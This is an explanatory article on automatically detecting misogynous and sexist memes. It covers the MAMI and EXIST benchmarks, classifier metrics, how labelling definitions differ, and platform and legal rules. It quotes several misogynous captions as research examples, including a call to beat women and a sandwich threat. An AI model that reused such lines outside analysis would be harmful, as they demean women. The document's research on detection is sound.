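# Automated detection of misogynous and sexist memes: definitions, labels and classifier bias

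## What is a misogynous meme, and why is it hard to detect?

In research on online abuse, a meme is an image with text laid over it, usually to be funny or ironic. People share memes on Reddit, Instagram and Facebook, and on websites for making them. Some memes demean women. Platforms carry too many images for people to check one by one, so computer scientists build programs that classify memes as misogynous or not, and sometimes also by the kind of misogyny they show.

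Much of this work is based on two public competitions, or shared tasks, in which teams build systems for the same labelled memes and the organisers score every system the same way. Systems must decide whether a meme is "misogynous" in MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification) and whether it is "sexist" in EXIST (sEXism Identification in Social neTworks). The organisers define the two words differently, so a meme can get one label but not the other. The MAMI organisers (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022) reported in *SemEval-2022 Task 5* that most of the submitted systems leaned towards the label "misogynous", because words and pictures typical of misogynous memes led them to mislabel harmless ones.

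### Text, picture and the two together

Sometimes a meme's misogyny is entirely in its words. Fersini and colleagues describe a meme in the MAMI collection that pairs a neutral picture of standing men with the caption "women need a good beating once in a while". In other memes, the misogyny depends on the picture. One shows a photograph of a woman with bruises beside the words "don't tell her twice", which don't mention violence.

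In the hardest cases, the caption and the picture are each innocent on their own. One MAMI meme pairs a neutral line of text with a picture of an ordinary object whose shape gives the line a sexual meaning. Only 6 of the 65 competing teams classified it correctly.

Neither the image nor the caption is therefore enough on its own to show whether a meme is misogynous. A photograph of a woman at a stove is a family picture when captioned "Sunday lunch for twelve". With "back to the kitchen", a stock phrase of misogynous memes, it becomes a joke about where women belong. The same phrase is harmless under a photograph of a chef coming home from holiday. *Misogynous MEME Recognition* (Fersini, Rizzi and colleagues, 2022) counts among the main difficulties of the task that two memes can share an image but differ in whether they are misogynous.

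Researchers at Facebook turned the same observation into a test. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the line "love the way you smell today", which is friendly over a picture of roses and mean over a picture of a skunk. For each hateful meme in their collection, the researchers tried to make two harmless twins, called benign confounders, one with the same text and a new image and one with the same image and new text. A program that reads only the text must give the same answer to the hateful meme and the twin with the new image, so it gets one of them wrong. A program that looks only at the image likewise gets either the hateful meme or the twin with the new text wrong.

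The test worked as intended on the models of 2020. Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Models that used only the image scored about 52 or 53%, and the text-only model scored about 63%. The best model that used both reached 69%, compared with 85% for trained human annotators. Those models are long out of date, but any system that ignores the image or the text still can't distinguish twin memes that differ only in the part it ignores.

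Humour also makes misogynous memes harder to detect. *Overview of EXIST 2024* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people tolerate prejudice more readily as a joke than as open disrespect, which makes a meme a good place to hide it. As a result, the message is often indirect. A hostile tweet may state outright that women are inferior to men, but a meme demanding a sandwich conveys this only to someone who already knows the joke. A program without that background has only a request for food to interpret.

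### From tweets to memes

Automatic detection began with text. Anzovino, Fersini and Rosso (2018), in *Automatic Identification and Classification of Misogynistic Language on Twitter*, assembled a corpus of misogynous tweets and tested classifiers on it. Shared tasks on tweets followed the same year, first in Spanish and English and then in Italian and English. *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)* (2018) reports that in the second task the best system for Italian correctly classified 84% of tweets as misogynous or not, while the best system for English, from a different team, reached 70%. Fersini, Gasparini and Corchs (2019), in *Detecting Sexist MEME On The Web*, then took a first look at sexist memes, comparing programs that used the text, the image or both. Gasparini, Rizzi and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmark dataset of memes with text transcriptions*,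 describe the collection behind that study as 800 memes, half of them misogynistic, which the team gathered in late 2018 and kept only where three experts agreed on the label. In May 2020 Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge and dataset for research on harmful multimodal content* (2020) opened a competition with $100,000 in prizes and more than 10,000 memes, in which women were one of many targets of hate. MAMI, in 2022, was the first large competition specifically about misogynous memes. EXIST, which had run on short texts since 2021, added memes in 2024.

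MAMI was Task 5 of SemEval-2022, part of a yearly series of competitions in language technology. The MAMI organisers collected English memes from social media and meme websites, and released 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Exactly half of the memes in each set are misogynous.

EXIST runs at CLEF, a European conference on evaluating search and language systems, and covers English and Spanish roughly equally. Its latest edition, EXIST 2026, has 3,984 training memes and 1,053 test memes, nearly all from the 2024 collection. Its meme and video tasks received results from 122 teams.

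The MAMI and EXIST organisers collected memes as they found them online, whereas Facebook's annotators rebuilt each meme around a licensed stock photograph and deliberately made the harmless twins. The MAMI and EXIST memes are closer to what people really post, but the organisers did not supply a matching twin for each misogynous one, so a program that relies on a single word or object can still score well.

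### What a classifier does

A classifier is a program that assigns things to classes, here "misogynous" and "not misogynous". Its developers give it thousands of memes that people have labelled, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its output fits those labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand.

A computer first has to turn the meme into numbers. *Recognizing misogynous memes* (Rizzi, Gasparini and colleagues, 2023) describes classifiers trained on MAMI. In the simplest one, an existing language model converts the caption into a list of 512 numbers, so that captions with similar meanings get similar lists. A small neural network combines these numbers into one score, and a final step converts the score into a value p between 0 and 1, which is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the meme is misogynous.

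During training, the classifier estimates the probability p that each meme is misogynous and receives a penalty based on the label people gave it. The penalty is −ln p if they labelled the meme misogynous and −ln(1 − p) if they labelled it harmless. Confident mistakes receive large penalties. For a misogynous meme, an estimate of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, while an estimate of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training procedure gradually adjusts the network's parameters to lower the total penalty.

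This penalty is also why the output behaves like a probability. If the classifier cannot distinguish between ten training memes, it must give all ten the same p. If people labelled seven of them misogynous, the total penalty is −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when 7/p equals 3/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. In general, the penalty is smallest when p equals the share of misogynous memes among the examples the classifier cannot distinguish.

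A classifier's output probability approximates the share of similar training memes that were labelled misogynous. Even a perfect estimate of that share would describe only the training memes. If most training pictures of women at a sink came with insulting captions, and the classifier relies too little on the caption, it will give a high probability to any picture of a woman at a sink.

Someone has to choose a threshold, often 0.5, and the program flags any meme that scores above it. According to Google's machine-learning course, a higher threshold tends to produce fewer false alarms and more misses, and a lower one does the reverse. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and no one can determine that from the training data.

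### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a harmless meme that the classifier flags as misogynous, and a false negative is a misogynous meme that it labels harmless. The table shows both for one of Rizzi and colleagues' stronger classifiers, which uses the caption and a list of things detected in the picture. The counts are calculated from the rates they report, rounded to two decimals, for the 1,000 MAMI test memes.

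| | Flagged as misogynous | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous memes | 430 (true positives) | 70 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Harmless memes | 215 (false positives) | 285 (true negatives) | 500 |

*Recall* is the share of misogynous memes that the classifier catches. It caught 430 of 500, so recall is 0.86. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. It flagged 645 memes, and 430 of them were misogynous, so precision is 0.67 and one flag in three was wrong.

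It is easy to raise precision or recall alone. A program that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags only the most blatant meme will probably have perfect precision. F1 combines the two using their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.75. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. With a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.02, the ordinary average would be 0.51, while F1 is 0.04.

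An F1 score also depends on which class counts as positive. If "harmless" is the positive class in the table, F1 drops to 0.67. For the yes/no decision, MAMI ranks systems by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is 0.71 for this classifier. EXIST ranks systems by a different official measure, but for the yes/no decision it also reports F1 for the sexist class alone.

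Macro-F1 and positive-class F1 are easy to confuse, and the mistake can be badly misleading. On MAMI, a useless program that flags every meme gets an F1 of 0.67 for the misogynous class and zero for the harmless class, so its macro-F1 is 0.33. Its positive-class F1 would rise with the share of positive memes in the collection. A macro-F1 of 0.80 can be very good, but this program would get a positive-class F1 of 0.80 if two memes in three were sexist.

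A classifier's precision depends on the proportion of harmless memes in the data, because each one could be wrongly flagged. A precision of 0.67 measured on a test set that is half misogynous therefore can't be expected to hold on a website where misogynous memes are rarer. Recall doesn't change with this proportion, as long as the misogynous memes themselves stay similar.

The last common measure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen misogynous meme than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose three misogynous memes receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones receive 0.7 and 0.2. The misogynous meme has the higher probability in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives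 1.

Because AUC ignores the threshold, two classifiers can have similar AUCs but flag quite different shares of harmless memes. The classifier in the table has an AUC of 0.786 and flagged 43% of the harmless test memes. Rizzi and colleagues also tested Visual-BERT, a larger model that learns from text and images jointly. It had an AUC of 0.773 but flagged 56% of the harmless memes.

All these scores depend on the memes used for testing, which is why researchers hold some back from training. When Rizzi and colleagues tested the classifier from the table on held-back portions of MAMI's training collection, its AUC was 0.889, about a tenth higher than on the official test set. On the official set, the share of harmless memes that the classifier correctly let through fell from 0.80 to 0.57, while recall on misogynous memes rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.86.

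## What counts as misogynous or sexist in datasets and under platform rules?

Whether flagging a meme is a mistake depends on the rule used to label it. Suppose a woman posts a meme mocking a man who told her to get back to her cooking. The meme is not misogynous under MAMI's rule but is sexist under EXIST's, so flagging it counts as an error only in the MAMI competition. The large platforms have their own rules, which match neither dataset's.

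### MAMI: an attack on women, however mild

Annotators labelled the MAMI memes using written guidelines, which Fersini and colleagues printed in an appendix to the task paper. A meme counts as misogynous when it presents "an offensive, sexist or hateful scene (weak or strong, implicitly or explicitly)" and the target is a woman or a group of women. The guidelines list four forms of misogyny: shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence.

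This rule is broad because "offensive", "sexist" and "hateful" are alternatives, so a meme can be misogynous without being hateful. Mild cases count too. Annotators rated the strength of each misogynous meme from one to three stars, but the label files that the competing teams received don't include the ratings. A one-star joke about women drivers and a three-star call to beat them therefore have the same label, and a classifier cannot learn from that label which is worse.

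The organisers also told annotators that a meme about women is not misogynous unless it presents an offensive, sexist or hateful idea against them. Neither a photograph of a woman nor the word "woman" is evidence of misogyny, but many of the classifiers trained on these labels treated both as evidence.

The guidelines are not entirely clear about mild sexism, because a meme can arguably fit the definitions of both "misogynous" and "not misogynous". The second covers memes that express no form of hate against women. A picture of a dented car with the caption "Women can't park" is sexist, so it is misogynous by the first definition. Many people would also say that it expresses no hate, which would make it not misogynous by the second. The organisers' remark supports the wider reading of "misogynous", since it repeats the words "offensive, sexist or hateful", but two careful annotators could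 still have labelled this meme differently.

### EXIST: sexism as a subject

*Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) applies EXIST's rule for tweets to memes as well. EXIST labels a post "sexist" if it is itself sexist, describes a sexist situation, or criticises sexist behaviour.

The rule makes more sense given that EXIST began with short texts, and women use Twitter to report what has happened to them. One of the organisers' examples is a tweet by someone who dozed off on the subway and woke to find a man's hand on her leg. A researcher studying how sexism appears online would want to find that tweet, although there would be no reason to delete it. A separate EXIST sub-task covers the author's intention, classifying a meme as either "direct" (sexist itself, or an incitement to sexism) or "judgemental" (it shows sexism in order to condemn it).

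EXIST also counts more kinds of content as directly sexist. According to the EXIST 2026 website, the category "ideological and inequality" includes content that discredits the feminist movement, denies that men and women are unequal, or presents men as the victims of gender-based oppression. A meme captioned "The pay gap is a myth" fits that description even if it shows no woman and insults nobody. MAMI's guidelines mention stereotypes about feminism and women's rights, but an annotator would first have to decide that the meme attacks women.

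EXIST and MAMI use the word "misogyny" differently. EXIST uses it for one category, "misogyny and non-sexual violence", which covers expressions of hatred and violence towards women. Only 51 of the 2,003 sexist memes in its training data have that category as their majority label. MAMI uses "misogynous" as the label for all its positive examples, and 2,810 of its 5,000 misogynous training memes are also labelled "stereotype". A reader who takes "misogynous" in its everyday sense of woman-hating will overestimate how hateful the MAMI memes are.

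### One "sexist" meme in five condemns sexism

Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent (2026), in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes*, report that annotators labelled 2,003 of the EXIST training memes sexist and 1,367 not sexist by majority vote, and tied on the other 614. Of the sexist memes, the annotators judged 1,306 direct and 405 judgemental, and tied on 292.

Of the 2,003 memes labeled "sexist", 405 (20%) have that label because they condemn sexism. The share is 24% among the English memes and 17% among the Spanish ones. If every tied meme were also a condemnation, the overall share would be 35%.

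Even if a detector reproduced EXIST's yes/no labels perfectly, a platform that deleted everything it flagged would remove about one meme that objects to sexism for every three directly sexist ones. The yes/no label works for finding posts that deal with sexism, but deciding which posts to remove also requires the intention label.

Intention is also harder to judge. Arcos and colleagues recorded how 16 volunteers reacted to the memes. The volunteers spent an average of 13.7 seconds on a meme that wasn't sexist, 15.8 on a directly sexist one and 17.6 on one that condemned sexism. Their eyes also stopped at more points on memes that condemned sexism. Viewers of these memes have to recognise the sexist idea and then notice that the author rejects it, which could account for the extra time, though longer captions would also slow people down.

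### Three memes under both rules

Three invented memes show where the datasets agree and where they part.

The first shows a woman at the wheel of a car, with the caption "Lost? The kitchen is back that way." MAMI's annotators should label it misogynous, even though the joke is mild, because it reduces women to a domestic role. Under EXIST's rule, it is sexist and its intention is direct.

In a feminist reply, a surgeon in an operating theatre looks into the camera, above the words "'Back to the kitchen,' said the man whose appendix I was about to take out." EXIST's rule makes this sexist too, with a judgemental intention, but it is not misogynous under MAMI's because it ridicules the patient. MAMI's guidelines don't mention condemnation, so an annotator who took them very literally might still label the meme misogynous because it describes a sexist scene aimed at a woman. The labels suggest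 that annotators mostly didn't read the rule that way. Fersini and colleagues found memes with feminist content among those that annotators had labelled not misogynous but at least three-quarters of the competing systems had flagged.

The last meme is a compliment. It shows a mother holding a sleeping baby, with the caption "Caring comes naturally to women. That's why every family needs one." EXIST's category "stereotyping and dominance" includes false ideas that women are better suited to being mothers or family caregivers, or to being tender and loving, so the meme is sexist under the written rule. It also seems to fit MAMI's description of a stereotype, a fixed idea about women's traits or role in society. But a stereotype counts in MAMI only if the meme as a whole is offensive, sexist or hateful, and MAMI's annotators generally did not see praise that way.

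### Hostile and benevolent sexism

In 1996 the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske proposed that sexism comes in two forms. Hostile sexism is open antagonism, such as the belief that women are incompetent or scheme to control men. Benevolent sexism is a warmer attitude, which holds that women are purer, gentler or more caring than men and that men ought to cherish and protect them. The warmth depends on women keeping to their traditional role. Glick and Fiske called the combination ambivalent sexism because the same person can hold both attitudes, for example by admiring devoted mothers while resenting ambitious female colleagues.

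The kitchen joke is an example of hostile sexism, and the compliment to mothers is an example of the benevolent kind. When Fersini and colleagues studied the errors of the competing systems, they noticed that some memes their annotators had labelled as free of stereotypes could be seen as benevolent sexism. They kept the labels because they believed these reflected what most people think today.

There is a good case for the decision to exclude praise. Most users would find it absurd for a detector to flag sentimental Mother's Day cards, and people without training in psychology can apply the rule. But people tend not to recognise benevolent sexism as prejudice, so a majority vote is a poor way to find it. Each label also rests on the votes of just three crowd workers, which is weak evidence of what "most people" think.

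The decision also affects the scores. Many of the systems labelled these memes as stereotypes, and each such label counted as a false positive. The typical meme showed men in a kitchen with text about women and cooking. Fersini and colleagues left open whether the systems had detected a subtle prejudice or only reacted to the kitchen. If they detected the prejudice, some of MAMI's false positives would be correct answers under EXIST's convention. The label is still defensible if the systems only reacted to the kitchen, but they would then probably flag harmless pictures of people cooking too.

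Training data that combines MAMI and EXIST will likely contain some contradictory examples. A model learns from the MAMI labels not to flag memes that praise women as carers, but may learn from the EXIST labels to flag them. Feminist replies create the same conflict, probably more often.

### How the definitions drift

Researchers often restate these rules in their own words, and the restatements don't always match. In *MEMEWEAVER*, Italiani, Gimeno-Gomez and colleagues (2026) present a classifier that compares memes with one another, and test it on both datasets. For comparison, they also gave the memes to general-purpose models with only a prompt containing a definition. They write that they took the definitions directly from the MAMI and EXIST guidelines, but their MAMI wording is quite different from the guidelines in the task paper.

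| Where the wording appears | What makes a meme positive |
|---|---|
| MAMI's guidelines for annotators | An offensive, sexist or hateful scene, weak or strong, implicit or explicit, that targets women |
| MEMEWEAVER's prompt for MAMI | Hatred, hostility or contempt toward women, including insults, demeaning content and the promotion of harm or discrimination |
| EXIST 2025 | Sexist itself, describes a sexist situation, or criticises sexist behaviour |
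| MEMEWEAVER's prompt for EXIST | The same three conditions |
| EXIST 2026 website | Describes a sexist situation or criticises sexist behaviour |
| CLEF's page for EXIST 2026 | Contains sexist expressions or behaviours |

The MAMI prompt replaces the word "sexist" and the statement that weak and implicit cases count with references to hatred, hostility and contempt. This makes its definition closer to the one in the introduction of the MEMEWEAVER paper, where misogyny involves deeper hostility than sexism, than to the instructions MAMI's annotators followed. The prompt and the annotators' instructions still overlap considerably. A meme that calls women stupid is misogynous under both, since the prompt includes insults and demeaning content, but they differ on mild jokes such as the one about parking.

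The prompt's definition matters when comparing models. On the MAMI test memes, Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the prompted models, reached a macro-F1 of 74.8 out of 100, against 77.4 for MEMEWEAVER. MEMEWEAVER was trained on thousands of the annotators' decisions, so it could learn their habits whatever the definition said, while Qwen2.5-VL had only the prompt. If Qwen2.5-VL followed the prompt and passed a mildly sexist meme that annotators had labelled misogynous, that would count as an error. Some of the 2.6-point gap may therefore come from the definition rather than from ability. Italiani and colleagues report no run with MAMI's original wording, so the size of this effect is unknown.

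The same paper contains a second, opposite change. In some experiments, Italiani and colleagues asked a model to write a short interpretation of each meme, which they then passed to the classifier. The prompt used EXIST's three conditions for both datasets, changing only "sexist" to "misogynistic" for MAMI. Under this prompt, criticism of misogynistic behaviour counts as misogynistic, which is not MAMI's rule. The scores don't show any clear harm from this. On MAMI, macro-F1 was 76.6 with these interpretations, 74.4 with plain descriptions of the picture, and 77.4 with neither.

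EXIST's organisers have also varied their own wording. The definition for memes on the EXIST 2026 website no longer includes the phrase about memes that are sexist themselves, though a stray closing bracket remains. Read literally, the definition excludes ordinary sexist jokes. This must be an editing slip, since the next sub-task is to identify which of the sexist memes are directly sexist. On CLEF's *EXIST* page, the test is whether a meme contains sexist expressions or behaviours. A feminist reply that quotes a sexist remark would meet that test, but a condemnation that quotes nobody might not.

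MAMI's task paper is slightly inconsistent about what counts as shaming. The main text includes criticism of women who break expectations about their behaviour, such as "slut shaming", but the definition that the annotators received covers only insults about the body.

None of these changes alters a label, because the annotators had already finished labeling. The written definition hardly mattered for older classifiers, which learned from the labels alone. A chat model given no training examples relies mostly on the definition, so an error in the wording can make its answers wrong.

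### What Meta forbids

Whether a platform should remove a post is a separate question from whether the post is sexist. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people because of protected characteristics, including sex and gender identity. The policy covers images as well as text, so it applies to memes.

Meta's definition differs from those in the datasets in two ways. It protects people but allows attacks on ideas, with narrow exceptions for content likely to contribute to imminent harm or discrimination. A meme that ridicules feminism can therefore stay up on Instagram, although it would count as sexist in EXIST. Meta's definition also protects men from attacks based on sex, whereas MAMI's rule requires a female target and EXIST's categories are about the treatment of women.

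Under this policy Meta removes slurs, comparisons of people to animals or germs, and claims that a group consists of violent criminals or sexual predators. It also removes insults about stupidity, worthlessness, ugliness or sexual promiscuity, and calls to exclude people from political life or the labour market. The exceptions are particularly relevant to women, since users may argue that women should not serve in the military, work in law enforcement or teach. Users may also call people mentally ill or abnormal on the basis of gender, and Meta allows some cursing at a gender when the context is a romantic break-up.

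The current text dates from a revision that also replaced the policy's old name, "Hate Speech". The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions, dates the revision to 7 January 2025. Meta's change log shows that the revision removed an explicit ban on comparing women to household objects or property. It also removed bans on statements that one sex is better than the other, such as "I believe that males are superior to females", and on expressions of hate and dismissal, such as "I hate" and "I don't respect", when they targeted a protected group.

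Content does not always become permissible when Meta deletes an example from its policy. Meta no longer lists "men are better" among its examples, but "men are born smarter" is still against the rules because Meta bans unsupported claims that one group is inherently more intelligent than another. Meta also still bans dehumanising speech, but the ban now covers comparisons to animals, pathogens and "sub-human life forms", not to objects such as dishwashers. Memes that present women as kitchen appliances are typical of MAMI and would count as misogynous there, but no line of Meta's policy has clearly covered them since January 2025.

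Meta's policy has a rule on harmful stereotypes but defines them narrowly, as dehumanising comparisons that people have historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude a group, often with a link to offline violence. Its examples include blackface and Holocaust denial. A joke that women belong in the kitchen is a stereotype under both datasets' definitions but probably not under Meta's. A moderator could remove it only by treating it as a serious call to keep women out of work.

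### Humour and condemnation

Neither MAMI nor EXIST makes an exception for jokes. Meta makes one for satire, but only if the author is mocking the rule-breaking content itself or attributes it to someone else in order to mock or criticise it. The exception covers a meme that repeats an insult to make fun of people who say such things, but not one that makes fun of women. Applying it means deciding what the joke is about, much as EXIST's annotators must when they separate direct memes from judgemental ones.

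Meta also allows people to repeat hateful speech to condemn or report it, as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, the company may remove the post. People who repeat sexist speech to object to it must therefore make their intention clear, and the irony that many feminist memes depend on can easily obscure it.

Before the rewrite, Meta required users to make their intention clear in more cases. The December 2024 version of the policy applied this requirement to people who cursed at a gender after a break-up or used gender-exclusive language to control who could join a support group. The current text drops the requirement in both cases but keeps it for condemnation, so a woman who quotes a slur to protest against it must still make her purpose clear.

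### A joke about a beaten woman

The Oversight Board's *Image of gender-based violence* (2023) concerns a misogynous joke that fit none of the platform's categories well. In May 2021 a Facebook user in Iraq posted a photograph of a woman with bruises on her face and body. According to the Arabic caption, she had written to her husband to ask for a veil, but a spelling mistake turned the word into "donkey", and he beat her for it. The caption said she got what she deserved and included laughing emojis throughout.

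The story was invented. The woman was a Syrian activist whom Bashar al-Assad's government had imprisoned, and the people who beat her were believed to have links to that government. A user reported the post three times in February 2023. No moderator reviewed the post within 48 hours, and the reports closed automatically. Meta removed it only after the Board chose the case.

Meta removed the post as bullying because it mocked the serious injury of a real, identifiable person. The company told the Board that its hate speech policy did not apply, since the post did not target anyone because of a protected characteristic. The Board agreed that the post was bullying but pointed out that, by Meta's reasoning, the same caption under a picture of an unidentifiable woman or a fictional character would have broken no bullying rule.

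That gap affects memes in MAMI's violence category. The meme with a bruised woman and the words "don't tell her twice" counts as misogynous in MAMI no matter who she is, but under the rules the Board examined, a moderator would have needed to know whether anyone could identify her. Memes often use stock photographs, film stills and cartoons, so many jokes about beating women would have fallen outside the bullying rule.

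The Board recommended that Meta develop a policy against content that normalises gender-based violence by praising, justifying, celebrating or mocking it. It mainly argued that although one joke may harm nobody directly, a steady supply of them makes violence seem an acceptable punishment for women who don't behave as expected. The Board acknowledged that several studies have found violence is more common where people treat it as normal, but few have tested whether one causes the other.

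In its reply, *Image of Gender Based Violence* (2023), Meta promised to carry out the Board's recommendation in full as part of broader work on the praise of violent acts. Its *Violence and Incitement* policy now bans the "glorification" of intimate partner violence and honour-based violence. This closes part of the gap because the target doesn't have to be identifiable. A joke that presents a husband as right to beat his wife would now seem to break the rule, even if the picture is a cartoon. But the Board had also asked for a rule on mockery, and mocking a victim is not obviously the same as glorifying what happened to her. The ban also doesn't cover jokes about violence by strangers, which are allowed unless they amount to a threat or break another rule.

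### TikTok's middle category

TikTok told Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, in 2025 that it had explicitly prohibited misogyny since 2022. Before that, it covered misogyny under its general hate speech rules. It also forbids explicit or implicit attacks on a protected group and the promotion of violence, discrimination or dehumanisation based on gender. TikTok's wording is closer to MAMI's than Meta's is because it includes implicit attacks.

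Content that only indirectly demeans a protected group may stay on TikTok but lose its place in the "For You" feed, which recommends videos to people who don't follow their makers. The guidelines that took effect in May 2024 contain the same provision (TikTok, 2024). This intermediate option seems well suited to mild memes like the kitchen joke, which a yes/no label handles badly. But it requires a judgement of degree, and MAMI's released labels don't indicate degree.

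A 2023 version of TikTok's *Community Guidelines* allowed limited exceptions for satire and counterspeech (speech that answers hateful content). TikTok does not treat a joking tone as harmless in general, however, and it sends users who search for certain misogynistic phrases to a website run by the charity Women's Aid. TikTok told Ofcom that the site explains how even low-level misogynistic language, which people may mistake for satire, helps to normalise violence against women and girls.

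### What the law adds

EU law sets a much higher threshold than any of these rules. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally incite violence or hatred against a group defined by gender, or against a member of such a group, by publicly spreading material online. A state may limit the offence to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting. The directive also requires states to ensure that such material is removed promptly. They have until June 2027 to write these requirements into national law. A meme that urges men to beat their wives could meet the definition, but a joke about women's parking would not, because it does not incite violence or hatred.

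The UK's approach focuses more on how platforms are run. According to TikTok's response, Ofcom's draft guidance on the safety of women and girls identifies four kinds of harm: online misogyny, pile-ons and harassment, online domestic abuse, and image-based sexual abuse. It sets out nine actions for companies, including assessing the risks to women and girls, testing how people might abuse a product, choosing safer default settings, reducing the circulation of gender-based harms, and giving users good ways to report them. A company that follows all nine would still have to decide for itself whether the kitchen joke is misogyny.

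The table shows how the rules apply to the three invented memes and to a joke about a beaten woman. The entries for the platforms and the directive are interpretations of the published texts, and a moderator or a court could decide differently.

| Rule | Kitchen joke | Feminist reply | Praise of women as carers | Joke about a beaten woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMI | Misogynous | Not misogynous | Usually not misogynous | Misogynous |
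| EXIST | Sexist, direct | Sexist, judgemental | Sexist, direct | Sexist, direct |
| Meta | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if it mocks an identifiable victim or glorifies partner or honour-based violence |
| TikTok | Removed as misogyny, or kept out of the feed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Banned if it promotes violence based on gender |
| EU directive | No offence | No offence | No offence | An offence only if it intentionally incites violence or hatred |

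## How is detection split into a yes/no decision and types?

MAMI and EXIST divide detection into steps because a yes/no label can't distinguish a mild joke from a call to violence. A system first decides whether a meme is misogynous or sexist, and then what kind of misogyny or sexism it shows.

### MAMI's two sub-tasks

Sub-task A is the yes/no decision, which 65 teams attempted. In Sub-task B, which 41 teams attempted, systems also assign misogynous memes to one or more of four types. Fersini and colleagues gave their annotators these definitions:

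- *Shaming* insults women because of some characteristic of their bodies, such as their weight.
- *Stereotype* presents a fixed idea about women. It may concern their role in society, their personality and behaviour at home, or their views on women's rights.
- *Objectification* treats a woman as an object, usually by dwelling on her physical appeal or by denying that she has any value as a person.
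- *Violence* covers physical or verbal violence in the words or the picture, including hints that someone intends to assert power over women by force.

According to *MuSeD* (2025), a paper on sexism in Spanish-language videos, the same four types were used for a collection of 800 memes that preceded MAMI. MAMI's organisers also searched for memes with these types in mind. Misogynous memes that fit none of them are therefore probably rare in MAMI, so a classifier trained on it has had little chance to learn about such memes.

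The types overlap because they describe different aspects of a meme. A joke that a fat wife should eat less and cook more insults her body and assigns her a domestic role, so it falls under both shaming and stereotype.

### The sandwich meme

In the file that the teams received, each meme is labelled 1 or 0 for "misogynous" and for each of the four types. Fersini and colleagues print one training example, a meme with the text "SANDWICH!!!!!! don't make me tell you twice woman." It is labelled 1 for misogynous, stereotype, objectification and violence, and 0 for shaming.

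The stereotype is that women prepare food for men, and "don't make me tell you twice" is a threat. Shaming doesn't apply because the text doesn't insult the woman's body. Objectification is less obvious, but the annotators may have thought the speaker treats the woman as an appliance that makes sandwiches on command, which would fit the part of the definition about having no value as a person.

Neither the task paper nor the label file includes reasons for the labels. Nothing in the file connects "violence" to the threat or "stereotype" to the sandwich. Training on this example therefore pushes a classifier to associate violence with the word "sandwich" as strongly as with the threat. Only other memes, such as harmless ones about sandwiches, can correct that.

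### The types are more common in the test data

The table shows how many of MAMI's misogynous memes have each type.

| Type | Training (5,000 misogynous memes) | Test (500 misogynous memes) |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 2,810 (56%) | 350 (70%) |
| Objectification | 2,202 (44%) | 348 (70%) |
| Shaming | 1,274 (25%) | 146 (29%) |
| Violence | 953 (19%) | 153 (31%) |

All four types are more common in the test data than in the training data. A misogynous meme has 1.45 types on average in training and 1.99 in the test. The overlap between stereotype and objectification also grew. Together they account for 698 labels on 500 test memes, so at least 198 memes have both. The training counts allow as few as 12 out of 5,000.

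Fersini and colleagues report these figures without explaining the difference. The test memes may contain more kinds of misogyny, or the annotators may have assigned more labels to similar memes. The second possibility would be worse for the competing systems, because they could not infer a change in the annotators' habits from the memes themselves.

A system that relies on the training frequencies will assign too few types to test memes. Suppose a classifier recognises a meme as misogynous but finds no evidence about whether the meme objectifies women. Based on the training data, it estimates the probability at 0.44, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so it withholds the label. In the test data, the label is correct for seven in ten such memes.

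### EXIST's three steps

EXIST has a yes/no decision (subtask 2.1), a decision about the author's intention (2.2) and a choice among five categories of sexism (2.3). The intention is direct if the meme is itself sexist and judgemental if it condemns sexism. Tweets have a third option, "reported", for posts that pass on a sexist incident that happened to the author or someone else. When Plaza and colleagues introduced memes in 2024, they dropped this option because they found hardly any memes of that kind.

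The five categories come from the first editions of EXIST, which covered only text. According to *Divided by discipline* (2024), a review of research on measuring online sexism, EXIST's organisers started from a dictionary definition of sexism as prejudice, stereotyping or discrimination based on sex, and experts then defined the categories. The table summarises the definitions on the EXIST 2026 website. The counts come from Arcos and colleagues and cover the 2,003 training memes that a majority of annotators considered sexist.

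| Category | What it covers | Memes with this as the majority category |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological and inequality | Discrediting feminism, denying inequality, presenting men as the victims | 586 (29%) |
| Stereotyping and dominance | False ideas about what women are suited to, or claims that men are superior | 451 (23%) |
| Objectification | Women as objects, or demands about how they must look | 440 (22%) |
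| Sexual violence | Sexual suggestions, requests for sexual favours, harassment, rape or assault | 137 (7%) |
| Misogyny and non-sexual violence | Hatred of women and violence towards them | 51 (3%) |
| No single majority category | | 338 (17%) |

These counts allow one category per meme, so they understate how often each category occurs. In the competition, a meme gets every category that at least two of its six annotators chose. If four annotators choose stereotyping and two of them also choose misogyny, the meme gets both labels in the competition but counts only as stereotyping in the table. The table probably undercounts rare categories the most.

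A meme that condemns sexism also gets a category, because EXIST counts it as sexist. The surgeon's reply to "back to the kitchen" would be labelled "judgemental" for intention and "stereotyping and dominance" for category. The number of memes in a category therefore includes those that object to that kind of sexism as well as those that express it.

### What the two sets of types leave out

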